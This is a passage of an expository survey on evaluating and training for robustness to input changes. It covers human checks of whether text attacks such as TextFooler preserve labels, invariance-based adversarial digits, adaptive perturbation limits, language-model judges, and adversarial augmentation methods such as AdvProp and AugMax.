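Suppose a model gets 70 questions right under every edit, 20 wrong under every edit and 10 right half the time. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.025, or 13%, comes from differences between edited versions of the same question. For the models the researchers tested, this share was as high as about half. But they ran each version only once, so they couldn't tell whether an answer changed because of sampling or because of a typing error. They therefore treat the result as an upper limit on the effect of the edits.

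Testers who study one particular change can also mistake a model's general sensitivity to wording for an effect of that change. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in the 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrases changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the gender-swap result may reflect general sensitivity to wording rather than gender bias. Neither figure shows how many answers would have changed if the model had received the original question twice.

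They applied the comparison to an earlier study that had found medical language models sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. Changing these had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method did find clear gender bias in a task that involved guessing people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect a real effect.

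## Human studies of whether the label is preserved

A flipped prediction is not an error if the correct answer changed too, as when someone turns a handwritten 6 into a 9. Text attacks can also change the correct answer. In one lukewarm film review, the word-replacement attack TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and a BERT classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive. In another, it turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Both counted as successful attacks, although the motorbike sentence no longer reads as praise. Both examples come from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), in which Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people how well such edits preserve meaning.

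### Asking people about reworded reviews

They tested TextFooler and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. For each attack and each collection of reviews, they picked 100 successful edits at random and had ten paid online workers compare each altered text with the original. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

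TextFooler's edits received an average rating of 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues proposed that an edit should average at least 4. For a typical pair, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common rating.

People's judgments depend on how the question is worded. Many earlier studies asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. "The film is good" and "the film is not good" could be rated very similar, even though their sentiment is opposite.

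Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that people would accept. TextFooler had allowed replacement words with a similarity score as low as 0.5, where 1 is the highest. The researchers raised this minimum to 0.9 based on workers' ratings of word pairs. After collecting ratings at five settings, they also set a minimum of 0.98 for the similarity of whole sentences. They then added a grammar checker and ran the attack on BERT again.

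| Collection | Average rating, original limits | Average rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The drop of 70 to 90 percentage points in the success rate is not the share of edits that people rejected, because the researchers reran the search with tighter limits instead of deleting bad edits from the original results. The tighter limits also exclude some good edits. For example, the original attack fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly affects the verdict, but the stricter attack found no successful edit for that review. The minimum for word similarity accounts for most of the drop. Removing it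 raised success on short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. The stricter figures are therefore probably too low as estimates of how often a valid edit exists.

The workers also judged meaning, which is not quite the same as the label. In one review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", which damages the meaning, but a reader would still know what the critic thought of the film. Conversely, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

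Hauser and colleagues claim that almost all the word-replacement attacks they analysed changed the text's meaning. Even if they are right, BERT's new predictions may still have been wrong, because many changes of meaning leave a review as positive or negative as it was.

### Asking people for the label itself

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tested this more directly by asking workers to label the altered text. They did this to build AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of a standard set of language tasks that includes sentiment, textual entailment and spotting duplicate questions. Workers had to label at least 85% of a practice batch correctly before they could take part. Five workers labelled each altered text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original one.

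Before anyone read the texts, a program removed many of them. It discarded edits that fooled one model but not two others, and word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. The table shows what happened to 100 successful attacks on sentiment classification by TextFooler and by TextBugger, which mostly introduces typing errors such as "fo01ish" for "foolish".

| What happened to the altered texts | TextFooler | TextBugger |
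|---|---|---|
| Program removed them: did not fool the other models | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Program removed them: too many words changed | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| Workers rejected them: fewer than four agreed | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Workers rejected them: the majority chose another label | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Kept | 9.4 | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their claim that around 90% of the attacks' outputs either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The program had removed most of the texts before any worker saw them, usually because they failed to fool another model. Those texts could still be valid tests of the model they were made to attack.

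Across five word-level attacks, the workers rejected about 53% of the altered texts on sentiment and 71% on the largest entailment task. They more often disagreed with each other than clearly chose a new label. Some rejections would have occurred without any attack, because the workers' majority vote was also wrong on 5% of unaltered sentiment examples and 15% of unaltered entailment examples. However, these error rates are much too low to explain the rejection rates.

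On sentiment, workers rejected roughly 22% of the texts from TextBugger, which introduces typing errors, compared with 63% of those from TextFooler, which replaces words. They also agreed with one another more about the TextBugger texts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when everyone always agrees, was 0.50 for TextBugger, 0.20 for TextFooler and 0.74 for unaltered sentences.

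Wang and colleagues recalculated attack success by counting only the texts they kept. TextFooler's rate on sentiment fell from 95% to 9%, and TextBugger's from 88% to 9%. These figures include the losses from the automatic filter, so they are too low as estimates of how often a valid attack succeeds. A rough correction is to multiply the original rate by the share of texts that passed the workers' check:

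TextFooler: 95% × 0.37 ≈ 35%
TextBugger: 88% × 0.78 ≈ 69%.

This correction assumes that the workers saw typical texts, which they probably didn't. The limit on changed words had already removed the most heavily damaged sentences, which would make the estimates too high. The requirement to fool several models could make them too low, since an edit that really reverses a review's sentiment should change every model's answer. Still, it seems likely that TextFooler's published success rates are inflated by a large factor and that BERT has a real weakness to word replacement.

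Models did badly on the texts that passed the human check. The larger version of RoBERTa got 96% right on the original sentiment task and 59% on its AdvGLUE counterpart, and changed labels can't explain all of the failures. The 59% isn't an estimate of how often rewording fools RoBERTa, because Wang and colleagues selected most of the texts for fooling models of the same kind.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text* (2023) was a larger survey that also asked about naturalness. Its 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 original and altered texts from three datasets and nine attacks. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer and could identify the exact altered word in 52% of cases. Morris and colleagues had found similar results on short film reviews, where workers recognised 57% of TextFooler's versions and wrongly suspected 19% of the real reviews. A noticeable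 edit can still keep the label. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but still praise. Whether a noticeable edit counts against the attack depends on whether a person would read the text before the model does.

### When the label changes and the prediction doesn't

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite error. An ordinary adversarial example exposes a model that is too sensitive, because its answer changes when the label doesn't. They looked for models that are too insensitive, or invariant, and miss a change that matters. Let O(x) be the label that people give to x. An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input x′ such that

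f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The model must have classified x correctly, and people must still recognise x′ as a member of some class, which rules out meaningless smudges.

Jacobsen and colleagues argued in 2019 that excessive invariance makes networks vulnerable. Their definition, as Tramèr and colleagues describe it, covered changes of any size that alter the true label but leave the output of one of the network's inner layers the same. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the final prediction instead and limited the size of the change. Without a limit, the test would be trivial, because if a classifier mistakes one real 3 for an 8, replacing an 8 with that 3 would count as a success.

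The researchers started from an MNIST test digit, say an 8, and searched the training set for digits of other classes. They rotated each candidate by up to 20 degrees, and shifted, slanted and resized it, to find the version closest to the 8. Suppose that was a 3. One method then changed as few pixels as possible. A program grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into regions, tried every combination of regions, and used a generative network to pick the result that looked most like a real 3. The successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A simpler method moved every pixel towards the 3 by at most ε, set to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale where black and white differ by 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, within a limit on the size of the change.

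Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

| Change | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, chosen by program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, chosen by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, edited by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, chosen by program | 37% |
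| Up to 0.4 per pixel, edited by hand | 88% |

This study shows that some changes of 0.3 on MNIST alter the correct label, although researchers had routinely treated changes of that size as harmless. Goodfellow and colleagues had defended 0.25 on the ground that people could still read the altered digits. That holds for noise from the fast gradient sign method, which isn't designed to make one digit look like another, but not for every change that a large limit allows.

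Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the digits that people had relabelled. The table shows how often each network gave the new label. Each network classified about 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Network | A few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training on noise up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

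The robust networks did worse than the ordinary one in every column, though the ordinary network wasn't good either. The samples are small, as only about 20 of the program's 100 changes at 0.3 had changed the label people gave. Binary-ABS also shows how misleading a conventional score can be. Measured against the original labels, it kept 60% accuracy under attacks of up to 0.4, but on the changes of that size that had altered the label, it agreed with people 8% of the time.

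One network had a certificate, a proof that at least 87% of the test digits would keep their correct prediction under any change of up to 0.4. Consistent with the proof, the network gave the original label to 96% of the program's altered digits, including those that people had relabelled. Its predictions matched people's labels on 63% of the program's digits and on only 12% of the digits edited by hand. The proof is mathematically valid, but it assumes that every altered digit keeps its original label, which is false for many of these digits.

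### Why training can make it worse

Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks on noise limits from 0 to 0.4, and the networks trained with higher limits missed more of the changes that people noticed. Even limits below 0.1 had some of this effect. The robustness did not extend beyond the training limit. A network trained on noise of up to 0.3 kept 92% accuracy against attacks of that size but only 7% against attacks of 0.4. The excessive invariance did extend further, and a network trained on noise of up to 0.2 was worse than an ordinary one at detecting real changes of 0.3 or more.

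A network can ignore such changes and still do well on the test set because a dataset can contain patterns that predict the label and are very hard to disturb, but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar account of fragile features, except that those predictive patterns are easy to disturb. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example of a pattern that is hard to disturb. It should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in handwriting generally, but it is fairly predictive in MNIST, where every digit is centred and tidied, and noise of 0.4 per pixel doesn't remove it.

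They make the argument precise with a small model. The true label is the sign of a number x₁, which is either 0.5 or −0.5, so noise above 0.5 can change the label. Another number, x₂, is either 1 or −1. It might match the label 99% of the time in the tidy dataset, but only slightly more than half the time in the wider world. A classifier that looks only at x₂ scores 99% on the dataset under any noise of up to 0.99, because such noise can't reverse the sign of x₂. It would count as extremely robust on a conventional test, although noise of 0.6 is enough to change the correct answer without changing the classifier's.

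A possible remedy in this model is to set x₂ at random during training, so that it stops predicting the label and the classifier has to use x₁. Data augmentation does this when it varies something that is truly irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST by rotating and shifting the training digits before adding the worst noise they could find. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits. Augmentation also made training against large noise limits harder, as expected if the networks could no longer rely on how MNIST happens to centre its digits. Even with augmentation, the networks trained against large noise limits did worse than an ordinary network.

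MNIST is a very simple dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes. For photographs, they offer examples instead of a full experiment. In one, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple changes the image by exactly the same distance in pixel space as random noise that people can't see. A classifier whose prediction stayed the same under every change of that size would still label the pineapple picture a goldfinch.

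Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues (2018), who found that changes of up to 25/255 per pixel could reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 photographs. Tramèr and colleagues also mention two CIFAR-10 defences that aim to withstand changes of 32/255. At that size, human judgement is no longer a firm standard for deciding that the network is wrong. The finding doesn't cast doubt on much smaller limits, such as the 2/255 that Kamath and colleagues used.

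### Scaling the allowed change

A distance measure aligned with people's labels would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. They call a distance aligned if every image x is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could store a single image of each digit and correctly label any new image by finding the nearest stored one. This is why nobody can write down a formula for deciding which changes preserve the label.

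Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, measure changes with an ordinary distance but let the size of the allowed change vary from one example to the next. To see why, suppose the inputs are numbers and the correct answer is A below 5 and B above it. The dataset contains 2 and 4.8, labelled A, and 5.2 and 9, labelled B. A tester who allows changes of up to 0.5 everywhere will move 4.8 to 5.2 and record a failure when a perfect classifier correctly answers B. With a fixed limit of 0.2, the tester avoids this mistake but would miss a classifier that wrongly answers B at 2.5, which is 0.5 away from the nearest example.

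If the limit on changes is too large, it can distort the score and also make training favor a less accurate classifier. Chowdhury and Urner consider a task with just two equally common inputs, one from each class, closer together than the allowed change r. A perfectly accurate classifier fails the robustness test on both, since each input lies within r of a point with the other prediction. A classifier that gives every input the same label fails on only one. Training for the best robustness score in this task therefore produces a classifier that is wrong half the time.

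Their alternative sets the limit by the distance to the nearest example with a different label:

ρ(x) = the smallest distance from x to an example of another class
allowed change at x = c·ρ(x), with c at most 1/2.

With c = 1/2, the tester may move 4.8 by up to 0.2, just as far as the boundary, because the nearest example of the other class is 5.2 and ρ is therefore 0.4. For 2, the nearest B is again 5.2, at a distance of 3.2, so the tester may move it by up to 1.6, and the point 2.5 now falls within the range of the test. Under this rule, the ranges of two examples with different labels cannot overlap. If the examples are a distance D apart, neither has a ρ greater than D, so neither range extends more than halfway to the other.

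The rule depends on having enough examples near the boundary. If the dataset contained only 2 and 9, ρ would be 7 and the tester could move 2 as far as 5.5, past the true boundary at 5. Chowdhury and Urner prove that this problem shrinks as the dataset grows, at least for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example and for tasks where each input has one definite label. With enough data, training such a classifier on points drawn from the adjusted ranges still brings its error arbitrarily close to zero. However, the number of examples their bound requires grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it offers no practical assurance for 784-pixel images. Their experiments used artificial data.

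The adaptive limit also doesn't address the misalignment that Tramèr and colleagues describe. It can stop a tester from turning one known digit into another, but MNIST's images are tidy, so the dataset probably doesn't include a digit halfway between an 8 and a 3. A tilted 8 may still be further from the original in pixel distance than the altered image that people read as a 3.

### Automated judges

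Paying five or ten people to read every altered text is slow and expensive, so researchers have long used programs instead. An early example, the sentence-similarity check in TextFooler, uses a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings on a standard test. But most of the edits that Morris and colleagues' workers doubted had passed this check. Similarity scores are least useful for screening attacks, because the search tries edits until one both passes the check and changes the prediction.

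Recent studies more often use a language model to check whether an edit keeps the answer, as Romanou and colleagues did for most of the edited questions they checked. They reported that 99.8% of the questions were intact. Even if the model had missed four out of five damaged questions, the true share of damaged ones would be only about 1%.

Most evidence on how closely such judges agree with people is indirect and comes from other labelling tasks. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared two language-model judges with 320 human labels of how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. Both judges matched the human label about 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. They did worst on the question where two human annotators also agreed least. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model had given in to a user's challenge. On 30 items that two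 people had both labelled, the people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395, and the judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.405 to 0.469. In this small sample, the judge was about as reliable as a second person on a question that people find hard.

These results may not carry over to label preservation. If they do, whether 82% agreement is good enough would depend on how many of the edits are valid. Suppose a judge is right about 82% of valid edits and 82% of invalid ones, and a tester gives it 1,000 edits. If half are valid, it accepts 410 valid edits and 90 invalid ones, so 18% of the accepted set is invalid. If only a tenth are valid, as might happen after an aggressive search, it accepts 82 valid edits and 162 invalid ones, so two thirds of the accepted set is invalid.

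Edits produced by an attack are even harder for a language model to judge, because the search selected them to cause errors in another language model. Networks often share weaknesses, so the judge may make the same mistake on the same sentence. A tester can check for this cheaply by having people label a random sample of the edits that the judge accepted from each kind of attack.

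## Training on the changes that fool the model

When a search finds a change that fools a model, it also produces a training example, because the altered input keeps its old label. Worst-of-10 training, which Engstrom and colleagues applied to rotations and shifts, is the simplest way to use such examples. Other methods use more directed searches or add a second term to the loss. Training in these ways can affect accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy), robustness to the kind of change used in training, and robustness to changes left out of training. Often one of these improves while another gets worse.

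### The min-max objective

Let w stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Random augmentation looks for the w that minimises the average loss under changes drawn at random from T. Adversarial training, in its general form, looks for the w that minimises the worst-case loss:

min over w of [mean over examples of max L(f_w(t(x)), y)], with t ranging over all of T.

Researchers call this a min-max problem because a search chooses t to raise the loss while training chooses w to lower it. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) describes the rationale for this training as the hypothesis that learning from hard examples should force a model to learn more robust features.

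Suppose the next training example is a handwritten 6 and T contains four changes.

| Change | Probability of "six" | Loss | Push on the score for "six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Tilt of 10 degrees | 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Shift of 2 pixels | 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Tilt of 25 degrees and shift of 2 pixels | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |

The last column is the size of the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score, which equals 1 minus the probability of that class. It measures how strongly a training step pushes the score up. Random augmentation picks one of the four changes at random, so its expected loss is 0.56 and its expected push is 0.36. Adversarial training runs the network on all four, finds that the combined change has the highest loss, and updates the parameters on that version alone, with a push of 0.75. If the update raises the probability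 from 25% to 65%, the loss on that version drops to 0.43, and the plain shift may now have the highest loss. The program therefore has to search again each time it trains on the digit.

The training update is sound if the search has found the change with the highest loss, because a small step that lowers the loss on that change also lowers the maximum loss, unless another change is tied with it. If the search misses the worst change, training minimises an underestimate of the maximum loss. Engstrom and colleagues showed that gradient search often misses the worst rotation.

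The objective also makes mistakes in T more harmful. If T accidentally allows a half turn, the 6 becomes a 9, and a network that correctly answers "nine" gets a very high loss because the label is still "six". A search for high loss will pick that change whenever it finds it. If 2% of the allowed changes alter the correct label, random augmentation trains the network on a wrong label 2% of the time, while worst-of-10 training can do so up to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of the time.

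### Hard examples and a consistency penalty

Training only on the hardest version of each image can also leave out the ordinary versions. In *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with clockwise rotations of 0 to 60 degrees, in steps of 15, and tested them on anticlockwise rotations too. One method always added a copy rotated by 60 degrees. Another tried all five angles and trained on the copy with the highest loss.

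They ran each method with and without a consistency penalty. If s(x) is the list of class scores for an image, before the network turns them into probabilities, the penalty is

λ‖s(x) − s(t(x))‖².

If the scores are 4 and 1 on the original photograph and 2 and 2 on the rotated one, the penalty is λ(2² + 1²) = 5λ. The idea is that a network that classifies the original correctly and gives nearly the same scores to its worst rotation must also classify the rotation correctly. The figures below are averages over the four angles in each direction.

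| Training | Upright | Clockwise (trained) | Anticlockwise (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation by rotation | 84% | 43% | 38% |
| Copies rotated by 60 degrees | 81% | 70% | 39% |
| The same, with penalty | 85% | 79% | 49% |
| Worst of five angles | 75% | 87% | 38% |
| The same, with penalty | 87% | 89% | 50% |

Without the penalty, worst-case training doubled accuracy on the trained rotations, but lowered it by nine points on upright photographs and did not improve it on rotations in the other direction. At 15 degrees anticlockwise, accuracy fell from 65% to 46%. Accuracy on upright images probably fell because the upright version is seldom the hardest of the five, so the network rarely trained on it. Worst-of-10 training caused no such drop on ImageNet, perhaps because ten random draws sometimes include only mild changes.

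The penalty repaired most of this damage, since it compares every altered photograph with the upright one. It also helped on MNIST, where plain worst-case training cut clean accuracy from 99.2% to 94.7% with rotations, and to 84.0% with contrast changes that included inverted digits. With the penalty, both figures were above 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Wang and colleagues tried nine strengths for it in these tests and reported the one with the best worst-case accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization* had already added a penalty of this kind to training on worst-case rotations and shifts, and also reported fewer worst-case errors.

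A specialised design can still transfer better than augmentation. A network built to handle rotation averaged 57% on the anticlockwise photographs, higher than every augmentation method, but it scored only 66% on the clockwise ones.

Robustness carried over further when Wang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on photographs with the finest detail removed. On ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, the corruption error (lower is better) was 80.6 with ordinary training, 74.8 with worst-case training and 64.6 with the penalty. Clean error also fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. A network that relies less on fine detail probably loses less when noise or blur destroys it, whereas training on pictures tilted one way helps little with pictures tilted the other way. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the networks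 that scored 64.6 had a further round of fine-tuning.

### Searching through ready-made operations

Five angles are easy to try one by one, but a typical augmentation program can combine many operations, such as tilting, darkening and inverting colours, at many strengths. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) trains a second network, the policy network, to choose the combinations. The policy network outputs several combinations, and the program applies them to batches of training images. The main network trains on the results, and its loss on each batch, after rescaling, serves as the policy network's reward.

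Many image operations have no usable gradient, so the program can't calculate how a slightly different choice would have changed the loss. Instead, it uses a trial-and-error rule, REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely if its reward, here the model's loss, was above average. If four combinations produce losses of 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4, the average is 0.9, and only the last becomes more likely.

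*A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) attributes a substantial improvement in generalisation to the harder images. It also says the method saves computation because the policy network learns from the main network's current state, which avoids training a main network to the end to evaluate each policy.

*Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* questions whether the chosen policies are strictly adversarial. REINFORCE is noisy, and the hardest policy keeps changing as the main network learns. The search is also weaker than the min-max objective requires, because it looks for operations that are hard for a whole batch. A tilt that fools the network on one photograph in twenty would barely raise the reward. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of the images rather than their difficulty.

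*AugMax* (2021) searches over mixtures. It builds on AugMix, which runs an image through three chains of one to three random operations each and blends the results with the original:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the outputs of the chains and the weights v add up to 1. AugMix draws m and the weights at random and adds a loss that penalises different outputs for the clean and blended images. AugMax keeps the random operations and looks for a harmful way to combine them. Changing the weights changes the image smoothly, so a program can follow the gradient here, at the price of extra gradient calculations for each image. All the ingredients come from the same photograph, which makes a change of label less likely than when a program blends a cat with a dog.

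*AugMax* reports better robustness than AugMix, which was already strong against corruptions such as noise and blur. But AugMix made a model perform worse under Yin and colleagues' changes of material.

### Turning the gradient into a natural change

A search that follows a gradient can try a much wider range of changes than one that picks from a list of operations, but following the gradient pixel by pixel produces noise that rarely occurs in natural data. In *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations*, Luo, Mobahi and Bengio start from the same gradient as the fast gradient sign method and keep only the part that a natural change could produce.

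One of their changes moves the contents of the picture slightly, by a different amount at each pixel. They assume that a spot keeps its brightness when it moves. Suppose that at some pixel the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness, and that the picture gets brighter towards the right by 0.2 per pixel. Moving the contents one pixel to the left brings a brighter spot to this position and raises the loss by about 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Let d be the list of these products for all pixels. The horizontal movements are then

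u = −(1/α)(I + γP)⁻¹d,

where α limits the size of the movement, P measures how much neighbouring movements differ, and γ sets how smooth the result must be. A second formula does the same for vertical movement. In one example, the warp raised the back of a garbage truck, and the network's answer changed to "minibus".

The other change recolours the picture while discouraging new edges in smooth areas, so whole regions shift in colour together. Recolouring a picture of a toy cow lowered a network's confidence in "cow" from 87% to 61%.

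Clean accuracy improved very little. The table shows averages of ten runs with networks trained from scratch. The existing method is whichever of basic augmentation, AutoAugment (a learned policy) and RandAugment (randomly chosen operations) performed best.

| Image collection | Best existing method | Best result with recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.70% | 95.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.41% | 77.45% |
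| STL-10 | 88.75% | 88.84% |

The gain amounts to 16 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Other combinations lowered accuracy. For example, adding warps to RandAugment reduced it from 74.56% to 70.14% on CIFAR-100. Luo and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether the networks became more robust to warps, recolouring or any other change.

The matrices are another obstacle. The movement matrix has a row and a column for every pixel, so it has about a million entries for a 32 by 32 image and 2.5 billion for a 224 by 224 image. All images of the same size can share it. Recolouring needs a separate matrix for each image, with three rows per pixel, although the researchers use an approximation to reduce the work.

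A structured change can also make the label wrong. Luo and colleagues repeatedly warped a photograph of a rugby ball, which flattened the ball beyond recognition, and the network classified it as "ski". The total movement therefore still needs a limit.

### New domains and object attributes

Some training methods aim at data of a kind that the network will meet only later, such as digits in a different style. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, generate an imaginary new domain that is hard for the current network. For each chosen image x, a program looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

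L(f(x′), y) − γ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖²,

where z(x) is the list of features that the network computes for the image. The first term makes the image difficult. The penalty keeps its features close to the original's, on the assumption that nearby features mean the same content. The program adds the new images to the training set, trains on the enlarged set and repeats the process. Volpi and colleagues report improvements on several unfamiliar domains in digit recognition and semantic segmentation.

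Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, change an image through its attributes, such as the size or material of an object. The tester has to name the attributes in advance but needs no test images. The method also needs a program, such as an image generator, that can redraw an image with given attributes. After a few ordinary passes through the training data, the method periodically takes a sample of images, adjusts the attributes of each in 10 or 15 gradient steps, redraws the images and adds them to the training set.

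Gokhale and colleagues introduce the method with a min-max objective, but the search they actually run minimises

class loss − β(λ₁‖z(x′) − z(x)‖² + λ₂‖a′ − a‖²),

where a and a′ are the old and new attributes. This is nearly the reverse of the search by Volpi and colleagues. It looks for images that the network still classifies correctly although their features and attributes have moved far away. Many of the new images therefore need not be adversarial augmentations at all. The low class loss protects the label, but only up to a point. With a large β, the generator drew several objects of different colours in one picture, so a question about "the colour of the object" no longer had one answer.

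Gokhale and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks: naming the colour of an object with an unfamiliar combination of material and position, classifying severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and reading MNIST digits that had been randomly rotated, shifted and resized.

| Test | Ordinary training | Volpi and colleagues' method | Gokhale and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of objects | 59.9% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
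| Transformed digits | 21.9% | 23.1% | 41.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 66.4% | 58.3% | 72.3% |

The digit result comes almost entirely from shifts. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 53.0% on shifted digits, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% on rotated ones. Adding more images helped, and accuracy on the combined test reached 51% when the new images equaled 70% of the training set.

These digit tests measure robustness only to the family of changes used in training, and they lack the most obvious comparison, a network trained on random rotations, shifts and scalings from that family. Random augmentation raised the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network to 96% even under grid search, though the changes were kept within narrower limits. It might well have beaten 41% here with much less computation.

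On the corrupted photographs, the method's gains did extend to changes not used in training. Training with extra images that differed only in blur raised accuracy on weather effects such as fog and snow from 70.6% to 78.4%, and on clean images from 90.6% to 91.3%. Adding noise to the search raised accuracy on noisy images from 45.5% to 65.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 89.3%. A rival method designed to resist pixel attacks reached 75.4% on noisy images but only 83.5% on clean ones. The figures for corrupted images are averages over corruptions that were not chosen to fool the network.

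### Separate statistics for adversarial images

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that adversarial training generally makes models more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, argue that this loss of accuracy is partly due to how networks normalise their internal signals. Their method, AdvProp, trains on pixel noise to improve accuracy on other images.

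A batch normalisation layer subtracts a signal's mean and divides the result by the signal's standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch of images. Suppose a signal has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on adversarial ones. If a batch contains equal numbers of each, the joint mean is 3 and the joint standard deviation is 1.87. A typical clean signal of 2 then becomes (2 − 3)/1.87 = −0.53 instead of 0. Later layers therefore receive signals normalised with statistics that fit neither kind of image.

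AdvProp gives the adversarial images normalisation layers of their own. A training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of clean images and attacks them, using the network with the extra layers.
2. It computes the loss on the clean images through the original layers.
3. It computes the loss on the adversarial images through the extra layers.
4. It updates the shared parameters to reduce both losses.

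The extra layers are then unnecessary for classifying ordinary images, so AdvProp drops them at test time.

Xie and colleagues report that EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, gained 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet. It gained more on images that differ from the training set: 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A (natural photographs that networks often misclassify) and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet (photographs redrawn with other textures). Bigger networks benefited more. These results show better accuracy on clean images and more robustness to changes the network wasn't trained on. They don't show that the final network withstands the pixel noise it was trained on, especially since it no longer uses the layers that processed that noise.

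With a five-step attack, the method takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Each batch needs five passes through the network to make the adversarial images, one to train on them and one to train on the clean images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which develops a faster version, tried reducing the computation by cutting AdvProp's training to 15 passes through the data, but accuracy fell sharply, to 66.8%.

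### Random and adversarial choice from the same set

AdvProp differs from ordinary training in several ways, so we can't tell from its gains how much the adversarial choice itself contributes. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) compared random and adversarial changes more directly. They used a normalising flow, a generative network that converts an image into a list of numbers, called its latent code, and can convert that code back into exactly the same image. Small changes to the code tend to produce natural-looking changes to the image.

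One version of the method adds random noise to the code, and the other moves the code three gradient steps towards a higher loss. Both versions then turn the altered code back into an image and train the classifier on it. The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | 5% of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Flips and rotations | 64.1% | 95.2% |
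| Random changes to the code | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial changes to the code | 80.4% | 96.6% |

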